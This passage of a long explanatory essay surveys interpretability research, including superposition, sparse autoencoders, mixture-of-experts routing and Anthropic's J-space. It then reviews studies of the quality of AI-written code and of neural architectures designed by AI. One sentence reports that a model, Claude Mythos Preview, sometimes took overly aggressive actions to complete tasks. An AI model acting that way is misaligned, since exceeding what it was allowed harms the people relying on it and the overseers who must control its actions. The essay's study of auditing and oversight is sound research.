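Even the separable parts can have misleading labels. Switching off the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, although the problems were in English. An auditor who relied on that label and approved removing the neurons would have made the model worse at arithmetic.

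### More features than neurons

A neural network can represent a subject without having any neurons dedicated to it. A *feature* is anything the network represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three topics: rain, tax and chess. It can represent each topic as a pair of activity levels, one per neuron, so that the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

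rain = (1, 0)
tax = (−0.5, 0.87)
chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several topics come up together, the network stores the sum of their pairs. To detect a topic, a later layer multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that topic's pair, adds the two products, and treats a negative result as zero.

| Topics present | Stored pair | Rain reading | Tax reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
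| Rain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A topic that occurs alone is represented at full strength. When two occur together, each is represented at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out. The scheme works well if the topics rarely occur together, which is true of most topics. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more directions that barely interfere.

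Neither neuron in the example is a module. Deleting the first removes rain and lowers the readings for tax and chess from 1 to 0.75. Deleting the second instead leaves rain unaffected but makes tax and chess indistinguishable. No deletion removes tax alone. The three topics are unrelated and are coupled only because they share neurons.

### Sparse dictionaries and circuit tracing

Someone who knew the three directions could still read the topics. To find such directions in real models, researchers train a small extra network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts a layer's activity into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

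activity = a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + … + error

Ideally, each direction in this dictionary stands for one concept. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used dictionaries of 131,072 directions for layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with 64 or 128 directions active at a time.

*Circuit tracing* uses a related tool, the *transcoder*, which is trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. Researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder and trace which entries activate which others between the prompt and the answer. This produces a diagram of the connections for that prompt, made of units that people may be able to name.

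Researchers can explain some behaviors with far fewer of these units than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that about 100 dictionary entries account for most of the ability of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to make verbs agree with their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons account for only half of it. But removing the error term, which is the part of the model's activity that the dictionary doesn't capture, severely disrupts the model, so the entries still depend on activity that researchers can't interpret.

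Circuit tracing has a similar gap. The substitute model matches the original's output exactly on a given prompt, but only because error terms add back whatever the transcoders missed. It also keeps the original's *attention* patterns fixed, and these control how information moves between positions in the text. The diagram therefore doesn't show why the model used some earlier words and not others.

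Researchers have no agreed figure for how much of a current model's computation these methods explain. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activity well without having found what the model learned. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), sparse autoencoders captured 80% to 90% of the variation in most parts of Pythia-70M, and about as much in an untrained copy. The limit would have been about 6% for purely random activity, so even an untrained network has regularities that an autoencoder can pick up.

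A stricter test is whether the whole model behaves the same with the substitute parts in place. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders did substantially worse on this test than keeping a limited number of the model's own neurons active, and that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". This conflicts with the verb-agreement result, and the survey acknowledges that published comparisons rank the methods differently. The dictionaries aren't yet reliably better units than neurons, even though superposition makes neurons poor units in principle.

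The labels on the units are often wrong too. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The overview also describes an experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that sometimes took overly aggressive actions to complete a task. When Anthropic blocked the features labeled "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern", the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them in thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

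Labels that people assign have the same problem. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an AI agent re-examine six circuits that human researchers had already explained. One component had the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it draws on the word or word fragment just before the current one. On 150 ordinary passages, it gave the most weight to that word or fragment in only 42% of cases.

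Some newer methods interpret a model without looking for parts. One uses an *activation verbalizer*, a second AI that learns to describe the model's internal activity in plain English. *The Story So Far* describes this as close to the state of the art, but notes that the verbalizer is itself a black box and guesses when it lacks the information. A verbalizer can help an overseer catch misbehaviour without showing which part of the model to fix.

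### Are experts modules?

Some language models appear to have modules by design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain sub-networks called experts, and a small *router* chooses a few of them for each *token* (a word or word fragment). Gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. If one expert handled medicine and another handled law, an auditor could examine them separately.

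Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert specializes in one subject. For each expert, they found the 20 dictionary features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had only one subject, its features would all fall into one cluster. By chance, they would fall into about 16.6. The average in gpt-oss-20b was 11.3, so its experts are slightly more coherent than chance but far from specializing in one subject. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

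Code and cookery may share an expert because, like rain, tax and chess, they rarely appear together and so can share without interfering. Developers also usually train the router to spread work evenly across experts. If the training text covers only a few subjects at a time, the router has to send parts of the same subject to different experts.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers tested whether a single neuron was enough to detect each of 58 concepts. Neurons inside experts did much better than neurons in ordinary models, especially when the router used a smaller share of the experts. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The test favoured experts somewhat, because it used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert being tested.

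The two findings are partly compatible, because an expert can contain clean neurons and still do many unrelated jobs. But the two teams disagree about whether one description can cover a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues' descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts, on a test where always answering "active" would score 0.67. On Lasy and colleagues' test, where always answering "active" scores 0.26, the same method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which lists an expert's separate jobs, scored 0.49. That is a real improvement, but an auditor still couldn't rely on such a description to predict when an expert will be active.

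Models built for the purpose can do better. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used very small experts and found that 15% of them specialized in a single topic. Even with ordinary experts, an auditor can be sure that an expert the router didn't choose for a token contributed nothing to that token at that layer. This helps explain a single answer, but is little help in predicting what the expert might do on another input.

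### Reading the messages between parts

If a network's parts are hard to understand, the messages between them may be easier to understand. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that a network must contain specialized modules and that modules that cooperate need a consistent format for their messages. In the essay's example, an artist couldn't make sculptures to order if the same description meant something different in each order. A researcher who deciphered such a format could read every message written in it. Changing a message should also have more predictable effects than changing weights, because the receiving module already acts on messages in that format.

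One commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of the MySQL database, objected that large working systems can lack clear internal boundaries. The commenter cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. Developers had optimized it over twenty years, using whatever variable was available for each change. The commenter suspected that a neural network would likewise use any connection that provided useful information.

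Another commenter replied that the function was only a small part of the program, that comments in its code divided it into five phases, and that even its complicated conditions used perhaps four to eight of its hundreds of variables. This is close to Simon's idea of near-decomposability, but it depends on somebody being able to find the phases, and nobody has labelled them in a neural network as the programmers did in MySQL.

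Anthropic has since found something like a shared message format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called the *Jacobian lens*. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over about a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers call the collection of these patterns the *J-space*.

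To test whether a Claude model uses J-space patterns, researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered four questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the same edit changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan, so four different computations were using the same pattern. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

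This supports the essay's claim about interfaces better than its claim about modules. The essay's predicted modules were a world model, a planner and a set of learned habits, each with its own boundary. The Anthropic researchers found a shared format but no obviously separable processors on either side of it. A hub that so many components use also increases coupling. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in a commentary on the research that, in the brain theory that inspired it, the workspace evolved to break the modularity of specialized processors so that they could share information. A program built around one hub like this would have a high propagation cost, even though the hub is the easiest part to read.

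Most of the model's processing also bypasses the hub, as the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of internal activity. When researchers removed its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage it was reading was in French, but continued it in Spanish when asked to. An overseer can therefore learn a lot about a model's deliberate reasoning from the J-space, but very little about its automatic skills.

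### What a new architecture could break

Today's networks therefore have some modules (such as those for languages), some readable shared signals, and a lot of computation that nobody has separated into parts. A new architecture could make auditing harder by making existing tools useless or by making the network itself harder to separate into parts.

Many of the tools depend on features of the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. Haklay and colleagues' agent examined attention patterns, which don't exist in a network without attention. The Jacobian lens needs a vocabulary of tokens and a *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. *Activation patching*, which copies a value from one run of a model into another to see what changes, should work on almost any network, but someone still has to choose which values to copy. Researchers can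 build tools for a new architecture, but that takes time. If AI systems redesign architectures faster than people can adapt the tools, the newest models will always be the least understood.

Better tools can't fully compensate for a design in which components' contributions can't be separated. Herbst and colleagues call the additive residual stream the key property that makes attribution possible. If two components add 3 and 5 to a total of 8, each has a definite share. If a new design multiplied their outputs instead, there would be no single correct way to divide the result, 15, between them. Researchers could still measure what happens when either component changes, but they would have to repeat the measurement for different values of the other.

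A search for better performance could also make models easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues associate sparser routing with cleaner neurons, but it became popular because it saves computation. An AI designer might make routing even sparser for that reason alone.

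## What does code written by AI look like so far?

AI already writes much of the software around AI models, which is the easiest of the three layers to measure. Most measurements so far come from everyday open-source programs rather than AI companies' own code. But the software that trains and runs a model is built from the same kinds of files and packages, so the results probably apply to it too.

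The module boundaries in AI-written code depend a lot on who started the project. An agent that joins an established project works within boundaries people already drew, while an agent that starts with an empty folder has to draw its own.

### Established projects that adopted AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI can change many files at once, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. The paper dates each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months. The result is the effect of adoption, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor.

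Warnings from static-analysis tools, which check code for likely bugs and bad habits without running it, rose by 30%. Complexity, a score that counts branches and loops and adds extra points when one sits inside another, rose by 41%. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained, and in a further statistical model, they appeared to slow later work.

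Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to agents that write and submit whole sets of changes with little supervision. They separated projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from projects that already used an AI code editor.

| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 806 that adopted Cursor (He and colleagues) | 3 to 5 times as many at first, no lasting gain | +30% | +41% |
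| 401 with no earlier AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| 117 that already used an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | no detectable change | +19%, not significant | +43% |

Some of this increase comes from larger programs, which tend to contain more branches. Program size doesn't seem to explain the rise in complexity in the last row, where projects added lines no faster than before. That row is the least reliable, because it uses only 73 comparison projects and because complexity in the adopting projects was already unusually high two months before they started using agents.

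Developers' plans could also distort the results in all three rows. A team may adopt an AI tool because it is about to build something large, which would have made the program more complex even without the tool. The researchers matched projects on past activity but couldn't match them on what the developers intended to do next.

Averages also hide large differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same agent data to compare projects that kept written instructions or settings for AI tools alongside their code with projects that didn't. Among projects with no earlier AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much without the files. The files may not have caused the difference, since teams that write instructions for their agents probably also review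 the agents' work more carefully. In a separate sample of company projects, developers never changed 74% of these files after adding them.

Researchers disagree about copied code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the research on AI-written code, cites an analysis by the company GitClear in which the share of copied and pasted lines rose and the share of moved lines fell. Programmers move lines mostly when they reorganize a program, so the fall could mean that they are reorganizing less. But Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in duplication after projects adopted agents. *Beyond Passing Tests* also describes a study that traced warnings in thousands of projects to AI-written changes. A substantial share of the problems were still present in the latest version.

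### Do the boundaries between modules hold?

Warnings and complexity describe what happens inside files and functions, so these results leave open whether AI tools make software less modular.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked at the connections between parts. They followed 151 Java projects for 13 months each, 74 of which had started using AI agents halfway through. An analysis program searched monthly snapshots for four kinds of structural fault:

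- parts that depend on each other in a loop
- packages that depend on less stable packages
- components that use many others and that many others use
- packages that have grown too large

The adopting projects' code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, and their number of packages grew by 9.7%. The number of structural faults hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). Faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines. If a program grows from 100,000 lines to 120,000 and still has the same 300 faults, its fault density drops from 3 to 2.5 per thousand lines.

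The 1.1% figure is less reassuring than it seems. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so the faults may have grown almost as fast as the code. The analysis program also failed on some of the largest projects, and the six months after adoption are a short time for a structure to decay.

A count of faults can also miss new coupling. In the earlier six-component example, the first link between the two groups raised propagation cost sharply without creating a loop between them. Larsen and Moghaddam found that standard coupling measures stayed stable, which makes a large hidden increase less likely, but they didn't calculate propagation cost.

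They suggest that their result may be compatible with the Cursor study because AI tools could be writing more complex code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, but they didn't test this. They cite earlier research in which about a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred alongside a structural fault, so one kind of problem can grow without the other. They also put code growth in the Cursor projects at 28.6%. If that is right, warnings per line barely rose, while complexity per line rose by about 10%.

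The difference might instead come from the samples. Most of the Cursor projects used TypeScript or Python, and half had three contributors or fewer. Larsen and Moghaddam studied only Java projects above a minimum size. To test their explanation, someone would have to measure both complexity and structural faults in the same projects.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that older models wrote code with more faults overall than human code but did well on encapsulation, which is close to Parnas's information hiding.

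Other evidence conflicts with this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study by Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more coupled code, and detailed prompts didn't prevent it. It also cites an experiment in which agents had to follow structural rules, such as keeping code in required layers. As the rules accumulated, the share of tests the agents' code passed dropped by an average of 27 percentage points. If agents respect boundaries only when it is easy, they may do well in a tidy, established project and badly elsewhere.

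### Architecture notes for agents

An agent starts each session with no memory of a project, so developers leave it notes in files such as AGENTS.md. A note might list the main folders and add a rule such as "the user interface must not import database code". Ghimire and Damian checked the notes in 3,346 open-source projects against the code.

The notes are usually right about where things are in the code. Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of the 41,090 references to folders and files were wrong, a rate similar to that of the introductory README files that people write for each other. When a change to the code made a reference out of date, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, usually in the same change.

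The rules about dependencies were less accurate. Of the 184 rules that a program could check, the code already broke at least 33 (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all of the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first notes for agents. One project banned a data-handling library in its notes while its code imported that library in 107 places. Many such rules describe the structure a team wants to reach, often while it is replacing an old library, but few are labelled as goals. An auditor who takes the notes as a description of the program will therefore overestimate how well separated its parts are. An agent gets contradictory guidance, because the surrounding code does what the notes prohibit.

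Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 violations among 7,480 changes made to the code the rules covered after the rules were in place. Changes with a visible trace of an agent broke rules 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other changes. The difference isn't statistically significant, and they estimate that a reliable comparison would need about seven times as much data. The low rates support the idea that agents mostly respect written boundaries in established projects, at least over the couple of months that a typical file had existed.

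### Can people maintain the code?

Complexity scores are only a proxy for how hard code is to work with. A more direct test is to give the code to someone who didn't write it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment of this kind with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The new developers took about as long whether or not the previous developer had used AI, and the quality of their code didn't differ significantly either. A further analysis suggested that any benefit to them from the earlier use of AI was small at most and very uncertain. AI did help the original developers, and those who used it had a median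 completion time 31% shorter than those who didn't.

This experiment is better evidence than the project studies in one respect, because developers were randomly assigned the code they received. But it tested a much more limited use of AI. It took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the assistants mainly completed lines and answered questions. A professional developer decided where each piece of code went, in an application that already had a structure. The experiment also covered only one round of changes, while the slowdown that He and colleagues observed came from problems accumulating over months.

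### Programs that agents start themselves

An agent that starts a program has no existing structure to follow. If it works alone, it also lacks the divisions between teams that, according to Conway's law, lead to divisions in the code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how such programs develop. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of code, and automatic corrections. An agent has to rework much of its code later if it wrote everything around Python at the start instead of keeping the language-specific code separate.

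The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests. At each checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The benchmark is therefore a good test of how agents design code without guidance, though the standard prompt told them only to meet the specification and didn't mention quality.

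Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(number of lines)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, so each "if" adds one. Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

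Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 64 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. The large one has a mass of 20 × √64 = 160, so erosion is 160/320, or 0.50. If the agent adds a new feature to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, its mass rises to 300 and erosion rises to 300/460, or 0.65. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 160/368, or 0.43.

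Across 15 models, erosion rose from the first checkpoint to the last in 77% of runs. The average program began with about four functions above or near the threshold and ended with 24. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, rose in 75.5% of runs. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best one, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading a user's options. Claude later replaced this tool with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The model never moved the repeated logic into a shared function. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes this as a general habit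 of copying and patching code where a programmer would reorganize it.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' programs were thus twice as eroded, though part of that gap may come from the kinds of programs compared. Many of the benchmark's problems require a small command-line tool, which naturally has one big function that handles the user's commands, while the human projects include large libraries made of many functions. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code, but they measure the agents' growth between checkpoints that each add a whole feature, and the human projects' growth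 between sampled changes that can be of any size. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems.

Erosion also doesn't measure modularity. It would fall to zero if an agent cut a huge function into fragments with a complexity of 10 each, even if the fragments shared all their data and made sense only together. A program with low erosion can also have dependencies between all of its files. The benchmark does show that unguided agents tend to add the code for each new requirement to a few functions, so a reviewer has to understand most of the program's logic at once.

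The agents themselves had little trouble with eroded code. A program's erosion was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only weakly correlated with how much that checkpoint cost (0.17). Training models on whether their code passes tests therefore does little to discourage erosion, at least in programs this small.

### Better prompts and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed wasteful habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. Both produced cleaner programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how much cleaner. The abstract reports reductions in initial erosion and verbosity of up to a third, while the main text gives the maximum reduction in erosion as 62.3% in one place and 57.6% in another. The raw averages support the 57.6% figure, since GPT 5.5's erosion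 fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with the list of wasteful habits. The paper's figures for verbosity are consistent, with a maximum reduction of about a third.

An erosion of 0.21 is below the human average, so agents can write well-divided code when asked. But the share of checkpoints that GPT 5.5 passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the two prompts raised costs by an average of 12% across the models. The code also kept getting worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and Orlanski and colleagues conclude that the prompts improved the initial code without slowing its decline. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it was given the list of bad habits. If GPT 5.5's erosion rose by 1.3 points per checkpoint, its advantage over the average human project would last for about ten more checkpoints.

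Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public results page for the benchmark, includes newer models. Several appear at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
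| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Newer models write less padding. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average of 0.19. Erosion has improved much less. Every model in the table is still well above the human average of 0.34, and GPT-6 Sol is worse than most of the models in the original paper. (The page lists GPT 5.4 at 0.28, but that figure matches the paper's run with the list of bad habits.) Waiting for better models may therefore not fix the structure of a company's code. The page gives only averages, though, so newer models' code might still decay more slowly.

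Two of the models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote much less eroded code at the highest effort setting, but each checkpoint cost about four times as much for Opus and three times as much for Astra. Opus also passed slightly fewer checkpoints at that setting. These models can write tidily structured code, but a customer who only wants code that works has little reason to pay extra for it.

### A million lines with no human programmer

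The largest well-described program that agents built from scratch is an internal product at OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team there started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and the team's internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, and Codex completed about 1,500 sets of changes. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

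The engineers described tasks in prompts, and agents did most of the writing and reviewing. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on missing tools and structure. The team tried giving the agent one long instruction file, but it took up space the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to more detailed documents.

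The team also imposed a strict architecture. Each area of the product has the same six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface. Automatic checks, which Codex also wrote, reject any change that breaks these rules and give the agent instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo says a company would normally postpone this kind of architecture until it had hundreds of engineers, but agents need it from the start to work fast without the structure deteriorating.

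One-way layers prevent the worst kind of coupling but still allow some. With six layers, a change at one end can reach at most all six, a change in the next layer can reach five, and so on. Changes can therefore spread across at most 21 of the 36 possible pairs of layers (counting each layer's pairing with itself), a propagation cost of 58%. If the layers could depend on each other freely, it could reach 100%. Lopopolo doesn't report a propagation cost for the real product.

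Even with these rules, the code drifted, because Codex copied the patterns it found, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but couldn't keep up as the amount of code grew. The engineers then wrote down principles, such as using shared tools instead of many homemade versions, and had agents regularly search for violations and propose small repairs. A person can check most of these repairs in under a minute.

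Codex's tendency to copy may also help explain why established projects fare better than the benchmark's programs. Much of what an agent copies in an established project is structure that people have already worked out, while in a new project it copies its own first attempts.

The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of an outside library so that the agent could read and change all of the code. As one would expect, reuse seems less attractive when code is easy to produce, though the replacement came with its own full set of tests. Lopopolo also accepts that the code doesn't always suit human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and readable for future agents. Nobody has tested how readable it is for an outside auditor.

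In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also says the team does not explain how it verified that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe Codex opening the product in a browser to reproduce bugs and test its repairs, but gives no figures for how many faults remained. Böckeler doubts that the approach would suit many older programs, which may be too irregular for strict rules to be worth adding.

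The product is also weaker evidence about AI design than its million lines suggest. Codex wrote all the code, but the engineers chose the layers and which dependencies to forbid. So the project mainly shows that agents can build something large within human-set boundaries that are enforced automatically. The Fridays spent on cleanup are probably better evidence of what agents do where no rule applies.

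Lopopolo admits the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay over years. OpenAI's product was five months old, while MacCormack and colleagues followed their commercial product for 15 years.

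## What do AI systems designed by AI look like so far?

AI systems also design parts of other AI systems, including the layers of neural networks, the recipes for training them, and the programs that turn a language model into an agent. Most published examples are small, because researchers have to train each new architecture to find out how good it is. So far, the designs resemble human ones. The AI usually modifies an architecture people invented, using parts people also invented, and people still decide how much of the network it may change.

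### Choosing from a human menu

*Neural architecture search* automated the choice between designs long before language models could write code. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit Barret Zoph and Quoc Le with first showing, in 2016, that a trained program could find networks as good as hand-designed ones. Later methods needed much less computing power, but nearly all of them chose from building blocks that people had written. One attempt to build networks from basic mathematical operations instead of these blocks required a prohibitive amount of computing power.

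Language models can write any architecture as code, so they don't need a menu to choose from. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't even give the model a starting design. But language models are trained on thousands of human papers and programs, so their designs still aren't independent of human ones.

### How ASI-Arch designs a layer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe one of the largest of these searches. Their system, ASI-Arch, redesigns one kind of layer. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *Linear attention* keeps a running memory of fixed size instead, so doubling the text only doubles the work. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design of this second kind, and repeated a loop with three steps:

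1. **Propose.** A language model reads one successful earlier design to modify, four others for reference, and a few relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 human papers. It writes the code for a new layer and explains the idea. Further checks reject near-copies and look for errors.
2. **Train.** The system trains a small network of 20 million weights with the new layer and tests it. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes.
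3. **Analyze.** Another model compares the result with those of closely related designs, works out which changes seem to have helped, and records its conclusions for later proposals.

The system ran 1,773 experiments, which took about 10,000 hours of processor time, or five to six hours each. Of the resulting designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these at 340 million weights, and 105 achieved state-of-the-art results at that size. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion weights. Averaged over 14 tests, DeltaNet scored 51.04% and Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 51.38%. The best of the five scored 52.01%, and the weakest scored 51.11%, below Mamba2.

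Performance wasn't the only thing that counted. ASI-Arch ranked its designs by this score:

score = ⅓ × (improvement in training + improvement on tests + judge's rating)

The system converts each of the three terms to a number between 0 and 1. The judge is a language model that rates each design on a ten-point scale, based on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. Raising a design's rating from 5 to 8 adds 0.11 to its total score. The first two terms level off as performance improves, so the judge had more influence late in the run. The proposing model was also instructed to write clean, readable code and remove outdated features. If the designs are tidy, that is partly because the search selected for tidiness, and a search for performance alone might have produced messier ones.

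### Parallel paths with learned gates

The 105 selected designs rely heavily on two familiar parts. One is the gate, a learned multiplier that controls how much of a signal gets through. The other is the convolution, which combines each value with its neighbours. More exotic mechanisms, such as ones inspired by physics, were rare among the selected designs, even though the instructions suggested looking to fields such as thermodynamics and topology whenever a proposal repeated an earlier idea. The judge may have favoured gates. On its scale, DeltaNet scores 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a human design that adds gates to DeltaNet, scores 10.

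All five finalists send information along several parallel paths and learn how much to use each one. PathGateFusionNet, for example, first decides how much of its input to copy directly. It then divides the rest between a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's original memory. For one token, the combination might be:

output = 0.6 × short-range + 0.3 × long-range + 0.1 × memory

An auditor can fairly easily see how much each path contributed by reading the three multipliers. But "short-range" describes which tokens a path can access, and training may have given that path many unrelated functions, as it did with the experts in gpt-oss-20b. Two of the finalists also set a minimum for their gates, so every path affects every token. An auditor therefore can't ignore any path the way they could ignore an expert that the router didn't select.

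The extra paths also use more resources. At 1.3 billion weights, the finalists needed 16.3 to 22.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with DeltaNet's 11.4, and trained 18% to 32% more slowly. ASI-Arch stopped any run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, but otherwise efficiency affected the score only through the judge's assessment. Adding a path for a small gain therefore carried little penalty.

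Another experiment suggests that ASI-Arch's improvements are at least partly separable. The system summarized its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other families of architecture. Average scores rose by 2.05 points in one family and by 0.35 and 0.14 in the other two, although the two smaller gains could easily be noise. An ingredient that works in several architectures is modular in the sense that matters for a training recipe. Rules about routing and gating carried over, but DeltaNet's method of updating its memory was hard to transfer.

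*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and test scores, so its architecture result isn't a second success. (The two papers give different sizes for the final training runs, 15 billion tokens in one and 100 billion in the other.) Its new results concern the training recipe. The system wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of academic text, such as deleting duplicates and leftover web-page code, and people can read and check rules like these. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1% on 18 tests, compared with 40.2% for one trained on the original.

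The system also invented new algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. One compares each answer's reward with that of every other answer in its group, whereas the standard method compares it with the group average. It also changes the limits on how far one update can move the model, and it randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens. Each change is easy to describe, but their combined effect on the weights is much harder to predict. This is equally true of training recipes designed by humans.

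### A team of sixteen AI researchers

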